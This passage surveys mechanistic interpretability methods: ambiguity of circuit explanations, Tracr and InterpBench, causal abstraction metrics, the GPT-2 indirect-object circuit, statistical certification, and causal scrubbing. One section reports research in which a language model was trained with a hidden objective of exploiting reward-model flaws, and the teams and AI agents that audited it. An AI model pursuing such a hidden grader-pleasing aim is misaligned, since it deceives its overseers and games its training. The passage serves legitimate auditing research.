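However, an interchange intervention can produce it. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 0, 1 and replaces the activation of S with its value from the input 1, 1. The output should stay at 1 if it does not depend on S and change to 0 if it does. At least one of the two interpretations must fail this test. Both passed earlier because the circuit-first strategy checks interpretations only against ordinary inputs.

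The same circuit has 24 interpretations, and in half of them P and Q swap roles. With a threshold of −0.003, P is 0 only when both inputs are 1, while a threshold of 0.321 makes it 1 only when both inputs are 0. When exactly one input is 1, P's activation lies between its values in those two cases, so a binary description has to group it with one of them.

Interventions rule out some explanations but still leave more than one. For this network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four of them had perfect mappings, twelve in total. The four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in which activations they call 0 and which they call 1, so removing the duplicates leaves two algorithms and six mappings. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other computes the complete XOR in the second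 hidden layer and then checks again that at least one input is 1. These are different claims about the network, so the problem is real, though smaller than the largest counts make it appear.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, each on a single logic gate. Over that range, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one minimal mapping.

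Networks with three neurons per hidden layer had fewer explanations per gate as the number of gates they were trained on at once rose from one to four. Adding more gates made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks, but each gate still had far more than one explanation.

Training to a very low loss reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but total interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so a perfect score is not evidence that training produced the mechanism.

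They also tried a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and one output. They could not list every circuit in the whole network, so they separated off the small final part and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it. This shows that more complicated data does not remove the ambiguity, but it is weaker evidence about larger networks, because they counted circuits only in a part about as small as the XOR networks.

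### Why the sparsest circuit was not enough

Preferring the simplest explanation does not always leave just one. Even after a circuit is chosen, it can have several interpretations, and the sparse circuit above still had 24. Explanations can also tie for simplicity. In the same network, either of two first-layer neurons can hold the value "at least one input is 1", and the resulting explanations are equally long. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from an overlapping group, shows the problem more generally with a model in which swapping two pathways changes nothing. No measure of simplicity that treats the pathways alike can prefer one of them.

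When explanations differ in simplicity, the difference may be too small to mean much. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Comparing description lengths would select one, but a gap that small could reverse if the explanations were written in another description language.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If several explanations predict what a user needs to know, the user can work with any of them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. It starts with a set of candidates that fit the observations, runs an intervention on which they disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It repeats these tests until no intervention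 up to a chosen cost can separate the remaining candidates. If the true model was in the original set, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the results of all interventions up to that cost.

They tested this on networks that read images of three coloured digits, where ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the labels based on shape 26 percent of the time. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The condition about the original candidates is essential, because when a network bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on, the procedure could issue worthless certificates without warning. Twenty random checks exposed 69 percent of these certificates.

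Another reply is that stricter tests may leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that causal abstraction, fully applied, requires an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes two sources of ambiguity. When explanations fit ordinary data equally well, restricting the kinds of explanation allowed helps. When a network has several pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour, researchers need more varied interventions. Adding tests never increases the number of explanations that pass them all, so this approach is sound in principle, but nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish two given explanations. If several explanations survive, the paper recommends reporting all of them. A realist who insists that the network runs one particular algorithm would still need evidence that singles it out.

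*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can never be unique, because changing the level of detail always produces another. Interpretations that differ in this way are fairly harmless, since a coarse description and a fine one can both be true. Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the level of detail fixed, so their explanations compete.

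Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks may mislead, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why. Later work suggests that at least some of it remains:

- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. A large network has so many subsets of connections that some must add up to nearly the same output, and if the chosen answer has a clear lead, small differences do not change it.
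- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits computed the same function, which makes the ambiguity less worrying.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices that a researcher could reasonably defend, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.
- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

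Physicists also accept rival descriptions. Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This comparison applies only to explanations that no experiment can distinguish. The two accounts of neuron S predict different results for an experiment that anyone with the network could run quickly, so there is no reason to accept both.

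### Compiling a program into a transformer

Enumeration shows how many explanations pass a test, but not which one is true. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by writing the program themselves. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a short program in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. Operations on each token separately become MLP layers, and operations that gather information from other tokens become attention heads. Tracr gives each variable directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses.

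One of their programs computes, for each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", an MLP layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the 14 numbers in the compiled model's residual stream, 12 hold the input and the other two hold the mark and the fraction. Anyone testing an interpretability method on this model therefore knows which components the method should find.

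Compiled transformers, however, look very little like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) observe in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero. They also lack superposition, the overlapping storage of more features than a network has dimensions. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on trained ones, or the reverse. Lindner and colleagues had tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream, but Gupta and colleagues note that components that were entirely zero remain zero after compression.

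### Training a network to contain a circuit

InterpBench is a set of 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs and one is a simplified version of a published language-model circuit. The method builds on interchange intervention training. The researchers assign each variable of the intended algorithm to a part of the network. During training, they replace a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, make the matching replacement in the network, and penalise the network when its output differs from the algorithm's.

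This still leaves a loophole. Training never swaps the parts outside the circuit, so they may do some of the work. The assigned parts can pass every test while another part also affects the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap a part that should be irrelevant:

total loss = task loss + interchange loss + w × strictness loss

The weight w was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained each of the 16 main models until, on held-out validation inputs, every swap inside the circuit had the predicted effect and no swap outside it changed the output. Without the strictness penalty, some parts outside the circuit had large effects.

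The trained models' weights were distributed much more like those of normally trained transformers than the Tracr models' weights were. In ablation tests on 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues removed the components that a circuit-finding method rejected at various cut-offs. The trained models' accuracy changed more like that of normally trained transformers than the Tracr models' accuracy did.

They then compared five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand were much less clear. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly. A refined version that averages over several gradients was a strong competitor to ACDC.

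The benchmark is good evidence about which methods can find a compact circuit when one exists. It is not evidence that ordinary training produces compact circuits, because Gupta and colleagues had to penalise every other part of the network to get one. The strictness penalty covers only inputs from the task, so parts outside the circuit may become active on other inputs. In the XOR networks, perfect interchange accuracy did not guarantee a unique algorithm, so a method that finds a different explanation of an InterpBench model is not necessarily wrong.

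### Which measures detect a false explanation

The scores also need testing. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations. These include a gas of individual particles, which the gas laws explain; a population of predators and prey; a Tracr transformer that ranks tokens; and a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502 processor. They also made false explanations for each system by altering the system, the explanation or the map between them. They tested more than thirty metrics, requiring each to give an error of at most 0.10 on the true explanations and at least 0.15 on the false ones.

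Only metrics based on interventions reliably separated the two. The measures that failed included matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs, information in the activations, and minimum description length computed from ordinary outputs.

Interventions alone were not sufficient either. In six experiments with subtle faults, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two. It compares only final outputs, so it can miss errors in the intermediate steps, and it never disturbs the parts that an explanation leaves out. The group's own metric, the causal abstraction error, detected all six:

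CAE = average over interventions of D(E, τ(M))

E stands for the explanatory model's values after an intervention, and M for the system's state after the matching intervention. The map τ translates M into the explanation's variables, and D measures the difference between the result and E. Some interventions change several variables at once, and some put random values into parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Without those random values, the metric missed two of the six faults.

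For most systems, 30 interventions were enough to detect a false explanation nearly every time, but rare errors took more. The group compiled ranking programs with Tracr and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which happens once in 15 times for a sequence of 15 tokens. Detection took roughly 2.5 interventions per token of sequence length. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare the error was rather than on the size of the transformer.

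The perfect score warrants some caution because the same group proposed the metric and designed the systems and the faults. The metric also scores an explanation together with its map, so a sufficiently contrived map can make a false explanation pass. This problem becomes severe with flexible maps. A later case covers a proof that, with such maps, any network can fit any algorithm.

### Finding a hidden objective in a language model

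Researchers have also trained known goals into large language models, though nobody can specify the circuits that implement them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal and asked others to find it. They trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use to train language models, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing the graders rather than a list of habits.

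Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (second networks that break activations into simpler features), prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

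This is a harder and more realistic test than recovering a logic gate, since the teams did not know what form the answer would take. But it does not show how much the internal methods contributed, because the teams that could look inside the model could also read training data that described the reward-model flaws. An objective that emerged by accident might leave no such documents. Identifying a model's objective is also much less specific than identifying a mechanism, since a team can name the objective correctly without knowing which computations produce the behaviour.

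Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers report that a single agent found the same model's objective in 13 percent of attempts, and that pooling the results of many investigations raised this to 42 percent. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models that had learned a behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. The success rate on planted behaviours therefore depends partly on how researchers planted them, and can't be applied directly to behaviours that nobody planted.

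## Indirect object identification: choosing a circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "Mary" is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. GPT-2 learned to do it from ordinary text, so there is no known mechanism to check an explanation against. The circuit that researchers found for the task has become the most studied one in any language model, and much of what they know about how circuit scores can mislead comes from studying it.

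### The proposed circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a network gives each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's score minus the repeated name's score. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time. The logit difference compares only the two names. The right name's average probability was 49 percent, so the network also gave a lot of probability to other continuations.

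The circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Where it acts in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it was |
| Induction heads | second "John" | Attend to "went" and supply the same information by another route |
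| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing |

### Tracing the heads with path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. It resembles an interchange intervention, but it changes only one route out of a component:

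1. Run the network on a sentence with three different names, so that none occurs twice, and record one head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but deliver the recorded output to one chosen destination. Every other head receives the original.
3. Recompute everything after the destination and see how far the logit difference falls.

With the final scores as the destination, three heads caused a large drop and two caused a large increase. The three that caused a drop are the name movers, which gave an average of 59 percent of their attention to the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The two heads that caused an increase are the negative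 name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that these make the network's predictions less confident, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training.

They then used the name movers as the destination and found four S-inhibition heads, which pass on the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Both signals affect the name movers, but position matters more. The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. When the researchers patched in outputs from those heads with a different position, the logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. With a different name in the same position, it fell less than 8 percent as much.

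Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether the circuit was missing any parts. When they removed all three name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had taken over. They suggest that the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, though they did not test this.

The circuit leaves the MLPs unexplained. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the network unable to do the task.

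### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit C without the rest of the network M by replacing the output of each head outside C with its average over sentences that used the same template but had three different names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. In the formulas below, F is the average logit difference and the backslash means removing a set of heads.

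Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the full network:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

The difference was 0.46, or 13 percent of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the network's performance.

Completeness requires the two to stay alike when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small

Suppose a network has two identical pathways, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if K is that pathway, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, while the network still works through the other pathway, so the difference is large.

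Minimality requires every head v to matter. For each one there should be some set K for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large

K is necessary because of redundancy. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes nothing until the other is gone.

Every head had an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, although some contributed little more than that. The circuit was weakest on completeness. There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a search built head by head to make the difference as large as possible. The first two kinds gave small differences, but the search found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the network's whole logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

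Wang and colleagues also built a simpler, naive circuit by leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness difference was only 0.1, so it was both smaller and closer to the network than the full circuit. Anyone choosing by size and faithfulness alone would have picked it. Tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, although the search made both circuits look about equally bad.

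The explanation also led to a useful prediction. If the network relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make it favor the wrong one more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the wrong name scored higher 23 percent of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4 percent of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

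### Automated search and its threshold

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with ACDC, the method that later did well on InterpBench. It treats the network as a graph whose edges are the connections between heads and MLPs. Starting from the output, it replaces the signal on one edge with its value on an altered input. It deletes the edge for good if

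D(network, circuit without the edge) − D(network, circuit with the edge) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the network's. A higher threshold τ deletes more edges and gives a smaller but less accurate circuit. Conmy and colleagues ran the search at many thresholds, which gives a range of possible circuits but no rule for picking one.

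Description length could supply such a rule. The divergence, measured in bits, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the network's answer using the circuit's probabilities. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges in this graph, so naming one takes about 15 bits, and an edge is worth including if it saves more than that in total. The threshold would be 0.015 bits per sentence with 1,000 sentences to explain and 0.0015 with 10,000, so the circuit would be larger in the second case. The search could still miss the shortest description, because it considers edges one at a time and many small losses can add up. In one experiment, the order in which it visited the edges changed the result.

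On a task where GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect object task, it could not find the negative name movers when Conmy and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, and it found them only at very low thresholds when they used the divergence. The naive circuit had the same problem. The negative heads are part of how the network works, but they lower its score on the task, so a search based on performance tends to delete them.

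Hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard for judging the search. Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The hand-made circuit for indirect object identification has 1,041 edges.

### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the procedure. The test measures the percentage of the network's logit difference that the circuit recovers, which was 87 percent in the original test.

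| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ignore the token position at which each head acts | Lower |
| Average over more sentences with three names | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

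Some variants gave scores above 100 percent, which means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full network's does. The version that ablated connections at specific positions had a median well above 100 percent. This is awkward because that version matches the original hypothesis most closely.

The last row of the table reflects only arithmetic. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 percent of the average difference. But the percentages for the individual sentences are 75 and 200, which average 137.5. A good average can also hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the sentences could span as much as 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

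Some of these choices have a right answer. If someone describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections. A finer test isolates whole paths through the network, as causal scrubbing does in the next case, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Other choices change which question the test answers. Miller and colleagues show this with the Tracr program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, the only information that matters on one connection is each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's signal with its signal from another input therefore changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the model. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position is part of the task. Three search methods had seemed to fail on this model, but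 all three found the reference circuit perfectly when the researchers used the same kind of ablation for the search and for the reference circuit.

The same applies to GPT-2. When activations are replaced by their averages over sentences with three names, the network still outputs a name, so the circuit has to explain only which one. If they were set to zero instead, the circuit would also have to explain why the network outputs a name at all. The circuit's 87 percent score therefore depends on the test and is hard to compare with scores from studies that used a different one.

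### Testing circuits statistically

A circuit also depends on which sentences the researchers sampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, describes circuit discovery as estimating an importance score for each component from a sample, then applying a selection rule such as a threshold. A component whose true importance is close to the threshold will be in the circuit for some samples and not for others. The paper notes that researchers seldom report this uncertainty. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey, adds that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete or minimal.

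Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full network on about half of the inputs (between 40 and 60 percent).
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the remaining parts do on an input should be unrelated to how well the full network does.
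- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should do more damage than removing an edge from a path that the researchers added at random.

Two Tracr circuits passed all three tests, and the indirect-object circuit failed all three. Failing the first test is only weak evidence against the circuit, since a circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the network on every sentence would also fail. The minimality result is more informative, because Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 percent of the edges with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with what Wang and colleagues found, since they tested whole heads and could remove other heads first. Passing the first two tests can also mislead, because a circuit passes if no fault is detected, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real fault.

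They also ran easier tests against random circuits. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the network's edges, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. So the circuit is far from arbitrary, though it falls short of the ideal.

Another problem is that researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop when the score looks good. An ordinary error bar assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and each extra check raises the chance of stopping on a score that is high by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides error bars that remain valid however often researchers check. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version gives a 95 percent error bar of about ±0.09 after 1,000 interventions, compared with about ±0.04 if the number of interventions is fixed in advance.

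A better version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true score, a bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as results come in. If the value is correct, the bettor has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher can rule out every value against which the bettor has reached 20. In Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions than the simple version. It also lets the researcher run more of the interventions that seem to make the explanation fail. It gives those results less weight in the average, so the score still refers to the original mix of interventions. On GPT-2's indirect-object circuits, the method showed that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods for finding circuits.

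### What a finite experiment can certify

In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues (not the group that studied addition modulo 23) ask which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish at all, and at what cost. A certificate is a rule that may stop the experiment and assert a claim, with at most a probability α of doing so if the claim is false. They prove that certifying a true claim takes, on average, at least

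ln(1/α) ÷ D*

interventions. D* is the information distance, the average amount of evidence that one intervention gives for telling the network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If the experiment only compares outputs, two systems that always give the same output are at distance zero, and no amount of data can tell them apart.

They applied this to a modified version of the indirect-object task. Each test uses two prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice, so their correct answers differ. They run the network on one prompt, but replace a set of heads' outputs at the last token with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt. The swap succeeds if the network then assigns a higher probability to the other prompt's answer than to the original one. A set is sufficient if the swap succeeds more than 90 percent of the time.

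For GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. As with the XOR networks, they could list every candidate instead of searching. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them. The five models were trained the same way and differed from each other only in random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices.

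| Model | Smallest sufficient set (layer.head) | Success rate | Median interventions to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 656 |

No pair was sufficient in GPT-2 small, where the best pair succeeded 47 percent of the time. In each of the other five models, exactly one pair was sufficient. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9 percent of the time, so this difference could not be seen from their accuracy.

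The seeds are more alike than they look from the head numbers, which are arbitrary labels within a layer. In all five models, one head of the pair is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10. With a cut-off of 95 percent instead of 90, two of the five would need a third head, although their circuits would be no different. GPT-2 small's three heads are all among the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found by path patching, which is good independent support for that part of their circuit.

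### Why a comfortable margin can still be expensive

The last column of the table depends mostly on how far the best set is above the cut-off. The formula gives a minimum of about 70 interventions for seed 81, at 97.5 percent, and about 21,000 for GPT-2 small, at 90.5 percent. Close to the cut-off, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed for certification.

But the claim is about the number of heads, and having heads to spare need not make it easy to test. Suppose the best pair of heads in some network succeeds 90.5 percent of the time, and adding a third, fourth or fifth head hardly helps. The claim that at most five heads are enough then has three heads to spare. Yet a network that did half a percentage point worse might need six, and the experiment has to rule that network out.

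He and colleagues found the same effect in integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. It measures how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. In one small network, this quantity always exceeded 0.5 bits by at least 0.389 bits, but the work needed to certify that it exceeded 0.5 bits grew with the inverse square of the distance to a point where the value suddenly drops.

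The usual method is to estimate each candidate's success rate on a batch of prompts and report any whose estimate meets the cut-off. With many candidates, some will meet it by chance. When every candidate's true success rate was at least half a percentage point below the cut-off, this method still falsely identified a set as sufficient 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. The certificates produced no such errors in 3,600 trials.

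Finding one set of three heads that works is enough to show that no more than three are needed. Showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set, and testing every pair of heads in a larger model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

He and colleagues then tested seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. They first searched for promising sets of heads and measured them in a pilot study. They then registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", along with the resources they expected each test to need, and ran new interventions. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and for 89 percent of those the resources used fell within the predicted range. They registered only claims that the pilot study had already suggested were true, which makes the high success rate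 less surprising. The accurate predictions of resource use are more impressive, since they mean that researchers can plan for such a test in advance.

### What the certificate leaves open

A certified claim means that swapping certain heads changes the answer often enough, for a stated set of prompts and a stated cut-off, but it doesn't explain how the heads do this. The three heads in GPT-2 small do not replace the 26-head circuit, because the two results come from different tests. Wang and colleagues tested which heads can do the task when all the others are ablated. In the newer test, everything else keeps running, including the name movers that turn the signal into an answer.

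The test can't determine which signal the three heads carry. Changing the repeated name from "John" to "Mary" also changes the position of its first occurrence, from the second name in the sentence to the first. The swap would succeed whether the heads passed on the name, the position or both. Wang and colleagues had to design inputs that changed one signal without the other before they could tell that position matters more.

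## Induction heads and bracket matching: testing a hypothesis by resampling

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the nonprofit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, introduced a general test meant to replace the ad hoc checks that researchers were designing for each new result. In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis has to state which property of the input each part of the network passes on. The swaps in GPT-2 small left that property unspecified.

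### How the test works

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a map between them. G is the network, drawn as a graph of computations. I, the interpretation, is a smaller graph whose nodes are usually properties of the input that people can understand. The map c assigns each node of I to a node of G. If the hypothesis is right, two inputs that share a property are interchangeable at the matching part of the network, and the parts that I leaves out can run on any input at all. The researcher makes all of these swaps at once:

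1. Pick a random input as the reference and note its right answer.
2. Start at the network's output and list the parts that feed into it. For each part that the hypothesis includes, pick a random input that agrees with the reference on the property in question.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis leaves out, pick one unrestricted input, which they all share.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each included part, with the input just chosen for that part as the new reference, until you reach the network's own input.
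5. Run the computation forward on this mixture and compare the output with the right answer for the original reference.

The average over many references is the scrubbed loss. Researchers usually convert it to a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

The result is 100 percent if the swaps leave the network's performance unchanged and 0 if the network does as badly as the baseline. It can also be negative or exceed 100.

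### One replacement by hand

Redwood's first test case was a transformer with three layers of two attention heads each, trained to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones and if the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones as one reads from right to left. According to the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the layer, counted from zero, then the head) check that the totals are equal and that the string starts with an opening bracket, and head 2.1 checks the running count from the right.

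Take `(())` as the reference. It is balanced, so it passes everything, and these replacements are allowed:

| Part of the network | What its new string must satisfy | Example | Is the example balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | Equal totals, starts with an opening bracket | `())(` | No |
| Head 2.0 | Equal totals, starts with an opening bracket | `())(()` | No |
| Head 2.1 | Running count never fails | `()))` | No |
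| Everything else | Nothing | `))((` | No |

None of the four strings is balanced, but the network should output "balanced" because each head received a string that passes its own check. If head 2.0 also responded to the running count, it would push the output towards "unbalanced" and the loss would rise. The Redwood researchers found that head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that fail only the running count.

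### The bracket classifier

The network's loss on random strings was 0.0003. For the baseline, the researchers shuffled its outputs among the strings, which gave a loss of 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare totals, and head 2.1 checks the running count | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% |
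| Adds where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| Adds where head 2.1 gets its information instead | 0.68 | 84% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% |

Including the first bracket made the hypothesis more accurate. The later additions made it more specific, so it allowed more swaps and could be wrong in more ways. A single run of the final version could combine 51 different strings.

It is hard to tell from these scores how good a hypothesis is. The 88 percent in the first row gives no sign that a check is missing. Under the hypothesis in the third row, heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on an earlier head, 0.0, which computes the proportion of opening brackets. When the researchers gave them that head's output on an unrelated string, the score fell only from 88 to 84 percent, so most of the score doesn't depend on this link being right.

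The baseline is also very easy to beat. Only 26 percent of the strings are balanced, and a classifier that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent would have a loss of 0.57, less than half that of the final hypothesis. With this classifier as the baseline, the 93 percent would become 48 percent and the 72 percent about −113 percent. The researchers reply that the scrubbed network is still very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and that it would probably easily beat the constant guess if its confidence were recalibrated. This seems plausible, since it was right 82 percent of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 percent of the time. But it also means that the 72 percent of loss recovered is far from a measure of how much of the mechanism the hypothesis explains.

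### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises B's score as the next token. For example, the surname Dursley splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so after a second "urs" the head predicts "ley".

In the usual explanation, this takes two heads. Every attention head forms a query from the current token and a key from each token it can attend to, then attends where they match and copies a value from there. A previous-token head in the first layer records at "ley" that the token before it was "urs". An induction head in the second layer uses that record as the key and the current "urs" as the query, and it copies "ley" as the value.

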